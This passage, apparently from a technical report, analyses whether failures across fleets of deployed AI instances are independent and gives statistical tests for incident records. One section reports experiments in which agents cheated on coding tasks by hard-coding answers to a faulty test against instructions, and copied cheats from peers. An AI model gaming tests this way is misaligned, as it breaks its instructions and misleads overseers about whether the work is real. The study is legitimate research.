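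A developer who isolates a failed instance prevents further failures if they spread by contagion, but does not lower a high rate that all the instances share. Records from many fleets would help distinguish the two, as would information about what caused each failure. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) combines both mechanisms in one model, with random differences between individuals and a Hawkes process for each of them. The model requires a series of events from each of many people. In a Hawkes process, unlike in Pfeifer's, the effect of each failure fades, so failures cluster even in the log of a single fleet. A rate that rises and falls for other reasons also produces clusters.

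### Contagion through a network

The Hawkes process does not represent which instance fails or which others it can affect. Liu, Sui and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent lifetime distribution from complex network systems aging*, simulated a network of components that are never repaired. A component with no failed neighbours has hazard h, and each failed neighbour adds φh, so φ measures the strength of the coupling. The system fails when 10 per cent of its components have failed.

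Liu and colleagues fitted three distributions to the simulated lifetimes and measured the misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. Among the distributions with a divergence below 0.2, they chose the one with the fewest parameters. For a square grid of 6,400 components, the misfit of the exponential law was 2.80 without coupling, 1.10 with φ = 10⁴ and 0.07 with φ = 10⁶. Strong coupling therefore brought the system's lifetime back to the exponential law. They found the same progression in three other kinds of artificial network and in a map of the power grid of the western United States.

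Without coupling, the grid fails at its 640th component failure. Its lifetime is the sum of 640 short waits and varies little, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.04. With very strong coupling, the first failure brings down the rest almost at once, so the grid's lifetime is practically the time to its first failure, which is exponentially distributed with rate Nh for N components.

This result differs from Drenick's, although both end in an exponential law. A series system with this kind of coupling has an exponential lifetime with rate Nh for every value of φ, because coupling has no effect until something has failed. The exponential law also fits worse as the system grows, whereas in Drenick's theorem it fits better. With φ fixed at 10⁴, the misfit rose from 0.02 for 100 components to 0.80 for 3,600 and 2.03 for 40,000. A larger system can absorb more failures before it reaches 10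 per cent, so its lifetime is more regular.

Liu and colleagues present their rule as a simplification of Marshall and Olkin's law, but the two behave differently. Under Marshall and Olkin's law, adding shocks that destroy pairs brings the first failure sooner. Stronger coupling in the simulations doesn't have this effect.

The network model matters to a developer who can tolerate isolated incidents but not a widespread one. Consider 10,000 instances, each with a hazard of 10⁻⁴ a week, and suppose that nobody restarts the ones that fail. The first failure comes after a week on average, with or without coupling. Without coupling, it takes about 20 years for 1,000 instances to fail, and the developer could predict that time to within a few per cent. With very strong coupling, it takes about a week on average, and nobody could predict when it would happen.

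In practice, operators would restart failed instances, and the longer they took, the further the failures would spread. Suppose each instance has four neighbours and φ is 10⁴, so that a failed instance adds a hazard of one per week to each neighbour until its operator restarts it. On average, the first failed instance then causes about 0.02 further failures if the restart takes an hour, about 0.5 if it takes a day, and about 2.5 if it takes a week, which is enough for the failures to spread through much of the fleet.

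## What AI deployments share and how far their failures are correlated

A common objection to using Drenick's theorem for AI fleets can be put in four steps:

1. The instances of a fleet have the same weights, so they have the same flaws.
2. Instances with the same flaws fail together.
3. If instances fail together, their failures are not independent.
4. If their failures are not independent, the times between the fleet's failures are not exponential.

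Instances with the same flaws tend to fail on the same inputs, but whether they fail at the same time depends on when those inputs reach them. Even simultaneous failures don't rule out exponential timing. Under Marshall and Olkin's law, the time to the first failure is exactly exponential even though a common shock can stop the whole fleet at once.

### Shared flaws and shared triggers

Suppose that each instance in a fleet of 10,000 handles 1,000 requests a day, and that one request in 70 million triggers a flaw that makes any instance fail. The fleet handles 70 million requests a week, so it averages one failure a week. If the requests come from different people with unrelated purposes, knowing when one instance receives a trigger doesn't help predict when another will. Drenick's theorem then applies, and the gaps between failures are approximately exponentially distributed with a mean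 of one week.

More generally, if n instances each receive requests at rate r, and a fraction q of requests are triggers, the fleet fails at rate nrq. The shared flaw determines q and therefore how often the fleet fails, but each failure happens when a trigger arrives. If the developer doesn't know q, the fleet has an unknown shared failure rate, as in the previous section, and the gaps between failures within each fleet are still exponentially distributed.

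Nuclear engineers also distinguish flaws from triggers. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines a common-cause failure as the concurrent failure of two or more systems after a single event triggers one systematic fault, or several causally related ones. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015) calls fault types and triggers the fundamental elements of such failures, and notes that a fault can go unnoticed until operating conditions activate it. In a nuclear plant, a shared fault usually has a shared trigger too, because all the protection channels monitor the same reactor. The same was true of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up in 1996 after both its guidance units shut down. They were running identical software on the same flight, so the same numerical overflow stopped both. By contrast, instances in an AI fleet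 mostly do different jobs for different people.

Instances can also fail together when something they share changes, such as when an update reaches the whole fleet at once. If the update makes every request fail, each instance fails within a minute and a half on average, so the update is in effect a common shock. If it makes one request in ten million fail, the fleet has one extra failure a day, in one instance at a time, and the failures are still close to a Poisson process, with a higher rate than before.

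### The layers of a deployment

Instances share more than weights, and each shared layer tends to affect the timing of failures in its own way.

| What instances share | Typical event | Usual effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Release of a new version | The shared rate changes, often for months |
| System prompt | An edit to the prompt | The shared rate changes, perhaps for days |
| Tools and serving infrastructure | A faulty configuration | Common shock |
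| Inputs | A new attack or a news event | Common shock if it reaches many instances at once, a higher shared rate if it spreads slowly |
| Records and messages | One agent reads another's work | Contagion |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless flaw in the weights. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the metaphors spread to answers given without that personality. The goblins appeared in separate conversations, at times that depended on when users asked questions. If serious incidents became more frequent by the same factor, the average gap between them would shrink from eleven days to four, but the incidents would be no more likely to coincide than independent events at that rate.

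The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Instances with the same weights can therefore have very different hazards if their prompts differ. OpenAI began training a later model, GPT-5.5, before it had found the cause, and that model had the same habit. Successive versions of a model may therefore have related failure rates, so that a bad version makes a bad successor more likely.

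Developers can change a system prompt much faster than weights. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The instruction had affected three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so fleets with different weights can share a prompt.

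Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse. Anthropic set a lower default amount of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April, and a caching bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. The three changes started and ended on six different dates in less than seven weeks, and the failure rate could have changed on each date. Anthropic writes that the overall effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because each change affected different traffic on a different schedule. Pooling the times between failures over those weeks would have mixed several failure rates.

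The caching bug is an example of a shared flaw with separate triggers. Anthropic meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic shipped the bug on a single day, but each session went wrong only after its user had taken a long break.

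Failures of serving infrastructure are the best match for the common-shock model. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that supports authentication, causing errors for some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's developer API. OpenAI (2026) reports two periods of disruption, of 51 and 34 minutes, about an hour and a half apart. Counting them separately would record a very short gap between two failures with one cause. Schedulers can also synchronise events that would otherwise be spread out. On 4 March, an internal system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available for several models (OpenAI, 2026).

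Inputs are the hardest layer to classify, because an attack's effect on the timing of failures depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose new attacks appear as a Poisson process, one every five weeks on average, and each causes a Poisson number of failures with a mean of five. The fleet then averages one failure a week. If all the failures from an attack come within an hour, the chance of four weeks without a failure is 45 per cent. If they come after independent, exponentially distributed delays with a mean of one week, the chance is 31 per cent. With a mean delay of 20 weeks it is 4 per cent, close to the 2 per cent for a Poisson process with the same average rate. Failures from the same attack share a cause in all three cases, but when the delays are long, the shared cause hardly affects the timing of the fleet's failures.

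An outage can set off a burst of similar inputs. On 3 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted logins and conversations in ChatGPT. Repeated attempts to connect then put more load on other systems, which, according to OpenAI (2026), slowed recovery in one region. The disruption began as a common shock, but the added load on other systems was closer to contagion.

### Errors on the same question

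In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of a model make the same mistakes. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer to choose from for each question. The errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models.

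If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their combined forecast is about as informative as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of a model whose errors have a correlation of about 0.67 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

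The figure of 1.4 applies only to copies that all answer the same question, so it does not imply that a fleet of 10,000 instances fails like a fleet of one or two. Let p(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x, and let p̄ be its average over all inputs. Two instances that receive the same input both fail with probability E[p(x)²], which is greater than p̄² if some inputs are harder than others. If the inputs are instead chosen independently, both instances fail with probability p̄², so their failures are independent even though they share weights.

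A single Llama agent in the study was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. With that error rate and a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of two copies answering the same question, both are wrong 23 per cent of the time. When they answer different questions, their errors are uncorrelated and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time. If they receive the same question at one moment in 1,000, the correlation between their errors at a given moment is 0.0007.

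The available studies of correlated model errors all compare answers to the same question or work on the same task, so they measure how far models share flaws but not how often instances fail at the same time.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found an even stronger association in an experiment with 18,000 missions, scored by fixed rules rather than by another model. In each mission, one agent handed its work to a second. When both were copies of Mistral Small 24B, they both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes the first agent passed on rather than from shared blind spots. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but choosing that model from a different company made no further significant difference.

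If the two copies fail equally often, the figure of 90 per cent means that when one fails on a mission, the other does too about 95 per cent of the time. The effect on a fleet also depends on how many other instances receive the same input at about the same time. If that number averages 0.01, an average of about 0.0095 other instances fail with each failed instance, and the exponential law remains a good approximation. If it averages 1,000, about 950 others fail too. The studies estimate the 95 per cent, but the number of instances that receive the same input could differ enormously between deployments.

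### Different models with the same flaws

Replacing some instances with another company's model removes only part of the overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities.

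These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, which matters more for failures. Models with little else in common can also give the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Because the models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, Spiro recalculated the correlations without the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

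The correlation between the three models' errors is weaker evidence than it looks for Spiro's conclusion that they are in effect one forecaster with some noise. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and guess independently, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, their errors still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Much of the measured correlation could therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro's finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is better evidence of a shared flaw.

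In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied which pairs of models fail alike. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, since text with similar patterns compresses well. They then tested the same models on ten separate benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers, correcting for tempting wrong answers by looking at how often other models chose them. Pairs whose writing had fewer patterns in common gave the same wrong answers less often. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.22 after they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

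This relationship is too weak for a developer to choose a backup model by it alone. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. The study is also observational, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

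Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, about 5 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 per cent. In beta-factor terms, there seems to be a separate cause that affects every model, though 17 problems is a small sample for estimating it.

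Shared flaws can also remain in code after the AI instances that wrote it have stopped running. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that AI coding agents had written independently in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which a failure correlation could be calculated, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Such programs will still fail on different days if customers run them on unrelated data.

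Training data probably accounts for part of the overlap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate failures that come from the sample of training data from failures that come from randomness in the learning process. Training again on the same data can help with failures due to randomness, because a new run may get right what the last one got wrong. It does little if the data contain no examples of a rare group of cases, since every new model will lack the same information. Instances in one fleet share a single training run, so the only randomness that differs between them arises while they generate answers. That randomness helps only with inputs on which the model sometimes succeeds.

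### Failures that spread between agents

One instance's failure can also cause others to fail if they read its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

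Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. In each network, one agent always cheated, on Vaid's instructions, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds.

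Some agents cheated without copying others. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, or about 21 per network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents must have cheated without seeing another agent cheat. They had all received the same faulty test, which is a shared trigger, and they had also seen honest neighbours fail it. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent.

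The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are better evidence of contagion. Adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. But contagion depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

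Because of these differences, a developer could not take a single branching ratio for a Hawkes process from these experiments and apply it to a fleet. If each of a cheater's six neighbours had a 44 per cent chance of copying, one cheater would lead to 2.6 others on average, far above the value of 1 at which failures start to multiply. On the second problem, the ratio was zero. Contagion also needs a channel, such as a shared code repository or message board. Instances that serve separate customers and never see one another's work have no such channel.

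Vaid's results also bear on how long the effect of one failure lasts. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no cheats in view, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. Replacing an agent therefore removed most of the effect, but catching the cheat did not. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated as well. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they limited cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents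 still cheated if the cheat they saw had been accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

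## How to test whether incident times are exponential

A statistical test can show that a record of incidents is hard to reconcile with an exponential law, but it cannot show that the instances fail independently, because random common shocks and a fixed shared failure rate both produce exponential gaps within a single fleet. Non-exponential gaps do not prove that shared weights are the cause, since growing traffic, late disclosure or pooling several developers' incidents can also produce them.

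The time to first failure and the gaps between incidents need separate tests. A fleet has only one first failure, and a single waiting time of, say, 40 days is compatible with almost any distribution. Testing the distribution of first-failure times therefore requires the time from release to first incident for many fleets, or for many releases by one developer. A fleet with 50 incidents provides 49 gaps, but they describe a fleet that is already running.

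An invented series will serve as the example for each step. It covers 200 days in the life of one fleet, starting from an incident on day 0. The fleet serves the same number of requests every day, and its developer releases a new version on day 120. The log for days 1 to 200 has 17 reports, four of which, all on day 144, describe the effects of one faulty update to a tool. Counting those four as one leaves 14 incidents, on days

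31, 43, 95, 124, 129, 143, 144, 152, 172, 175, 177, 187, 191 and 197.

The gaps are 31, 12, 52, 29, 5, 14, 1, 8, 20, 3, 2, 10, 4 and 6 days.

### Preparing the record

The analyst should define an incident before looking at any dates, and should ask how many incidents the record misses. If each incident has the same chance q of being recorded, independently of the others, an index of dispersion of I among all incidents becomes 1 + q(I − 1) among the recorded ones. When one incident in ten is recorded, an index of 3.2 shrinks to about 1.2. Incomplete reporting can therefore make a clustered stream of incidents look like a Poisson process.

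The next step is to choose how to measure time. Lindqvist notes that "time" in these methods can be any quantity that never decreases, such as operating hours or kilometres driven. For an AI fleet, the natural choice is often the number of requests served. If traffic rises steadily from zero and the failure rate per request is constant, incidents measured in calendar time cluster towards the end of the observation period. After 14 incidents, the trend test described below would give about 2.2 on average, enough to suggest that the model is getting worse when only the traffic has changed.

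Evans, Drew and Leemis (2008), in *The Distribution of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramer–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Test Statistics*, had to choose a clock for nuclear meltdowns. They measured time in reactor-years, which put Three Mile Island at 1,548 and Chernobyl at 3,372. They found no obvious clock for the two space shuttle losses, because launch and landing carry their own risks and a longer mission adds exposure in orbit. An AI agent that works alone for hours poses a similar problem, since its risk may depend on the number of tasks, the hours worked or both. An analyst who tries several clocks should report all the results, not only the one that looks most exponential.

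Then the analyst merges reports that have the same root cause. Here "root cause" must mean the trigger, such as an update or an outage, not the underlying flaw. Otherwise every failure due to the shared weights would merge into a single incident, leaving nothing to test.

Merging removes the evidence of common shocks and of contagion, so the analyst should also run the tests on the unmerged reports. In the invented series, the merged gaps have a coefficient of variation of 1.03. The unmerged reports have three extra gaps of zero, which raise the coefficient to 1.22.

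The test should use the dates when incidents occurred, not when they were disclosed. If a developer has 13 incidents a quarter and publishes them all on the last day, the disclosure dates have twelve gaps of zero for every gap of 91 days, and a coefficient of variation of about 3.5, whatever the timing of the incidents. Some incidents from the most recent months will also not have come to light yet, so it is safer to end the record early enough for most reports to have arrived.

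### Trend

Louit, Pascual and Jardine (2009) warn in *A practical procedure for the selection of time-to-failure models* that reliability studies often assume, without checking, that the gaps between failures are independent and identically distributed, and so choose the wrong model. Lindqvist describes the usual procedure, which is to test for a trend before fitting any distribution to the gaps.

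If incidents form a Poisson process with a constant rate, and n of them occur in a period of length τ, their times T₁, …, Tₙ are scattered like n independent points chosen uniformly from that period. Their sum has mean nτ/2 and variance nτ²/12. The *Laplace test* compares the actual sum with this mean:

U = (T₁ + … + Tₙ − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12)).

Under a constant rate, U is approximately standard normal. At the 5 per cent level, a value above 1.96 suggests a rising rate and a value below −1.96 suggests a falling one. The formula assumes that the record ends on a date fixed in advance. If the record ends at an incident, the analyst sets τ to the time of that incident and leaves the incident out of both n and the sum.

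In the invented series, the 14 times add up to 1,960, compared with an expected 1,400. This gives U = 560/216 = 2.59 and a p-value of about 0.01, so the rate was probably not constant.

Lindqvist cautions that a large U shows only that the incidents are not a Poisson process with a constant rate. Clustering can produce a large U without any trend. If the gaps are independent but have a coefficient of variation of 1.7, U has a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1 over a long record, so it falls outside ±1.96 about a quarter of the time. Lewis and Robinson correct for this by dividing U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps. For the invented series this gives 2.59/1.03 = 2.5, which is still significant.

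The Laplace test can also miss a real trend. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, describes a prototype that failed at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours in a 1,500-hour test, while engineers fixed the cause of each failure. The Laplace statistic is only −1.33. Another statistic, 2 × Σ ln(τ/Tᵢ), gives more weight to early failures and has a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom if the rate is constant. Its value for the prototype is 37.2 with 20 degrees of freedom, and a constant rate would produce a value that high only about 1 per cent of the time. Neither statistic is good at detecting a rate that is high at both ends of the record and low in the middle, so it also helps to plot cumulative incidents against time.

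An analyst with short records from many fleets can add up these logarithms across fleets, using each fleet's own τ. Even a fleet with only two or three incidents, too few to test alone, contributes to the total. Lindqvist (2014) points out in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* that the combined test allows each system to have a different constant rate. In an example there, three systems with six failures among them give a total of 8.89 with 12 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.58.

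### Correlation between successive gaps

The lag-one correlation measures whether long gaps tend to follow long ones, which they should not do in a Poisson process:

r₁ = Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)(Gᵢ₊₁ − Ḡ) / Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)²,

where Ḡ is the average gap. With n independent gaps, r₁ should lie within about ±1.96/√n. For the invented series it is 0.22 and the limits are ±0.52, so there is no clear sign of correlation. Almost all of the 0.22 comes from one pair of neighbouring gaps, 52 and 29 days. One very long gap can dominate this statistic, and replacing the gaps by their ranks or logarithms makes it more stable.

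A rate that changes in long spells produces a positive correlation. In the earlier example of a fleet that alternates between 0.5 and 5.5 incidents a week, the correlation is about 0.3 if the spells are long. An analyst would need roughly 80 gaps to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### The distribution of the gaps

Only now does the analyst test the exponential law itself. Sort the gaps from shortest to longest and convert each into the probability that an exponential gap with the same mean would be shorter:

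zᵢ = 1 − exp(−G₍ᵢ₎/Ḡ).

If the law holds, these values should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far they depart from that:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σᵢ (2i − 1)[ln zᵢ + ln(1 − zₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)].

The analyst multiplies the Anderson-Darling statistic A² by 1 + 0.6/n, where n is the number of gaps between incidents, and rejects the exponential distribution at the 5 per cent level if the result is above about 1.32. The statistic gives extra weight to the shortest and longest gaps, where clustering and long quiet spells show up.

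The threshold has to account for the mean being estimated from the same data. Stephens (1979), in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic*, explains that an estimated parameter brings the fitted curve closer to the sample than the true curve would be. If the mean were known beforehand, the threshold would be 2.49. A test that used 2.49 with an estimated mean would accept many poor fits.

The Lilliefors test is a simpler alternative. It measures the largest vertical distance between the fitted exponential curve and the observed proportions. For more than about 30 gaps, it rejects the exponential hypothesis if this distance exceeds 1.06/√n. It also allows for an estimated mean, unlike the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose threshold is 1.36/√n.

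For the 14 invented gaps, the adjusted A² is 0.15. NAG's *G08CLF*, the documentation of a commercial statistics routine, gives an example with 26 values in which an adjusted statistic of 0.165 has a p-value of 0.98. The invented gaps fit even better, although incidents were more than five times as frequent after the release as before it. The A² statistic ignores the order of the gaps, which holds all the evidence here that the rate changed. An analyst who skipped the trend test would have reported a Poisson process with one incident every two weeks, when the fleet was by then having about one a week.

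When dates are recorded only to the day, two incidents on the same day have a gap of zero, which makes ln z₁, and therefore A², infinite. The unmerged reports in the invented series have three such gaps. One remedy is to scatter each day's incidents at random within the day, repeat the test several times and see whether the result changes. Rounding to the day otherwise matters little when the average gap is two weeks, but it would distort the whole distribution if the average were a day or two. *Robust Estimation of Self-Exciting Generalized Linear Models with Application to Neuronal Modeling* (2015) gives a similar warning about the width of the time bins used in testing models of firing neurons.

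### Counts over several window lengths

The index of dispersion, I, detects patterns that are not visible in single gaps. To estimate it, the analyst splits the record into m windows of equal length, counts the incidents in each, and divides the sample variance of the counts by their mean.

If incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, (m − 1)I has approximately a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, and I has a standard error of about √(2/(m − 1)). Computing I for several window lengths helps show how long any clusters or busy spells last.

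| Window (invented series) | Number of windows | Index, merged incidents | Index, unmerged reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 days | 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 40 days | 5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

For the merged incidents, the index is close to 1 in short windows and rises to 2.2 in the longest, as it would if the rate changed slowly. But there are only five of the longest windows, so the standard error is 0.7 and the p-value is 0.065. Without merging, the index is about 2 even in the shortest windows because of the burst on day 144. A team that has to answer every report should plan with the unmerged figures.

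Running several tests on the same record also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst ran five independent tests at the 5 per cent level on a true Poisson process, at least one would reject it 23 per cent of the time.

### Fitting a changing rate and testing again

When the rate has changed, the useful question is whether the incidents are Poisson apart from that change. The analyst estimates the rate λ(t), adds it up to get the expected number of incidents by time t, and uses this number as a new clock:

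Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du, with sᵢ = Λ(Tᵢ).

If λ is correct, the rescaled gaps sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁ are independent and exponential with mean 1 (the *time-rescaling theorem*). *Efficient Convex Optimization Methods for State-Space Heartbeat Dynamics Models* (2026) uses this theorem to check models of heartbeats. The theorem also applies to contagion, where λ includes the effect of earlier failures. For example, *Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition* (2022) uses it to test fitted Hawkes processes.

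The obvious model for the invented series has one rate before the release and another after it. The series has 3 incidents in the 120 days before the release and 11 in the 80 days after it, so the estimated rates are 0.025 and 0.1375 a day. If the rate had been constant, the chance of 11 or more of the 14 incidents falling after the release would be 0.4 per cent. This calculation is valid only because the release date was known in advance. An analyst who searched the record for the largest change would find a small p-value much more often, even if the rate were constant.

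Rescaling multiplies each gap before the release by 0.025 and each gap after it by 0.1375. The gap from day 95 to day 124 spans the release, so it becomes 25 × 0.025 + 4 × 0.1375 = 1.175. After rescaling, the Laplace statistic falls from 2.59 to 0.26. The adjusted A², calculated with a mean of 1, is 0.57, still well below 1.32. The two-rate model therefore passes both tests, while the constant-rate model has a lower A² but fails the trend test.

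The usual thresholds are only approximate at this stage. Kling and Vetter (2024), in *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes*, point out that the standard procedure treats the rescaled gaps as independent exponentials even though the analyst estimated the rate from the same incidents. They propose a *parametric bootstrap*, in which the analyst simulates many artificial records from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and recalculates the test statistic. The analyst rejects the model if fewer than 5 per cent of the artificial records fit as badly as the real one. Kling and Vetter prove that this works in large samples for Poisson processes with a changing rate, but they rely on simulations for processes with contagion.

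Almost any incident record will pass the test if the fitted rate is flexible enough. With a separate rate for every gap, each rescaled gap would equal 1, and even a rate with a step every few incidents would account for most clusters. The steps should be placed at known events, such as releases, prompt changes and large customers joining, and there should be far fewer steps than incidents.

### First incidents after releases

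To test the first-failure law, the analyst uses the time from each release to its first incident instead of the gaps. Many releases will have no incident before the developer replaces them, and dropping these releases makes the estimated mean time far too low. Suppose five releases each ran for 90 days, three had first incidents after 20, 50 and 80 days, and two had none. Averaging the three known times gives 50 days. Under an exponential law, the right estimate is the total time up to the first incident or replacement, divided by the number of first incidents, which is (20 + 50 + 80 + 90 + 90)/3, or 110 days.

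The tests need the same correction. NIST notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test generally requires complete samples. *Kaplan-Meier based tests for exponentiality in the presence of censoring* (2020) compares several tests that can use incomplete samples. The analyst can also fit a Weibull law twice, once with its shape free to vary and once with its shape fixed at 1, which makes it exponential. If L₀ is the likelihood of the data with the shape fixed and L₁ the likelihood with it free, the analyst rejects the exponential law when −2 ln(L₀/L₁) exceeds 3.84.

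All these methods assume that developers replace releases for reasons unrelated to an approaching incident. Lindqvist notes that maintenance crews violate the equivalent assumption for machines, because they usually know something about a machine's condition and service it before it breaks. A developer that withdraws a release after a few near misses will likewise remove some of the shortest waiting times from the data, and the remaining releases will look safer than they were.

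When each release has a constant hazard but the hazards differ between releases, the data can look as though the hazard falls within each release, as with Proschan's aircraft. If the developer keeps a release running, that release's later incidents can help distinguish the two cases.

### How many gaps are enough

With two gaps, a test has almost no power. Evans and colleagues tested the two nuclear waiting times, 1,548 and 1,824 reactor-years, and obtained a p-value of 0.082, which is the chance that two exponential gaps would be so nearly equal. They concluded that it was reasonable to model meltdowns as random events. But their formulas show that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't give a p-value below 0.31 when one of two gaps is much longer than the other, so it could not have detected a strong improvement or deterioration in safety. The Anderson–Darling statistic does not have this limit,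 and Evans and colleagues prefer it for detecting such changes.

For larger samples, the Weibull shape k gives a convenient measure of power. A shape of 0.8 means more very short and very long gaps than under the exponential law, with a coefficient of variation of 1.26. The standard error of the fitted shape is approximately

SE(k̂) = 0.78k/√n.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shape of 0.8 at the 5 per cent level, the difference of 0.2 must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Using the standard error for k = 1 throughout gives

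n = (2.8 × 0.78/0.2)² ≈ 119.

Multiplying the 0.84 instead by the smaller standard error for k = 0.8 gives about 105 gaps, so an analyst needs roughly 105 to 120.

With 18 gaps, the standard error of the fitted shape k is 0.18 at k = 1. A fitted shape of exactly 1 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.64 to 1.36, which corresponds to coefficients of variation from 1.62 down to 0.74. That range includes 1.6, the value for the fleet with busy and quiet spells, so a fitted shape of 1 from 18 gaps is weak evidence against even a large change in the rate.

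Large changes in the incident rate are easier to detect when they happen at a known date. A test that compares equal periods before and after a release needs about 17 incidents in total to detect a fivefold increase with 80 per cent power, and about 70 to detect a doubling.

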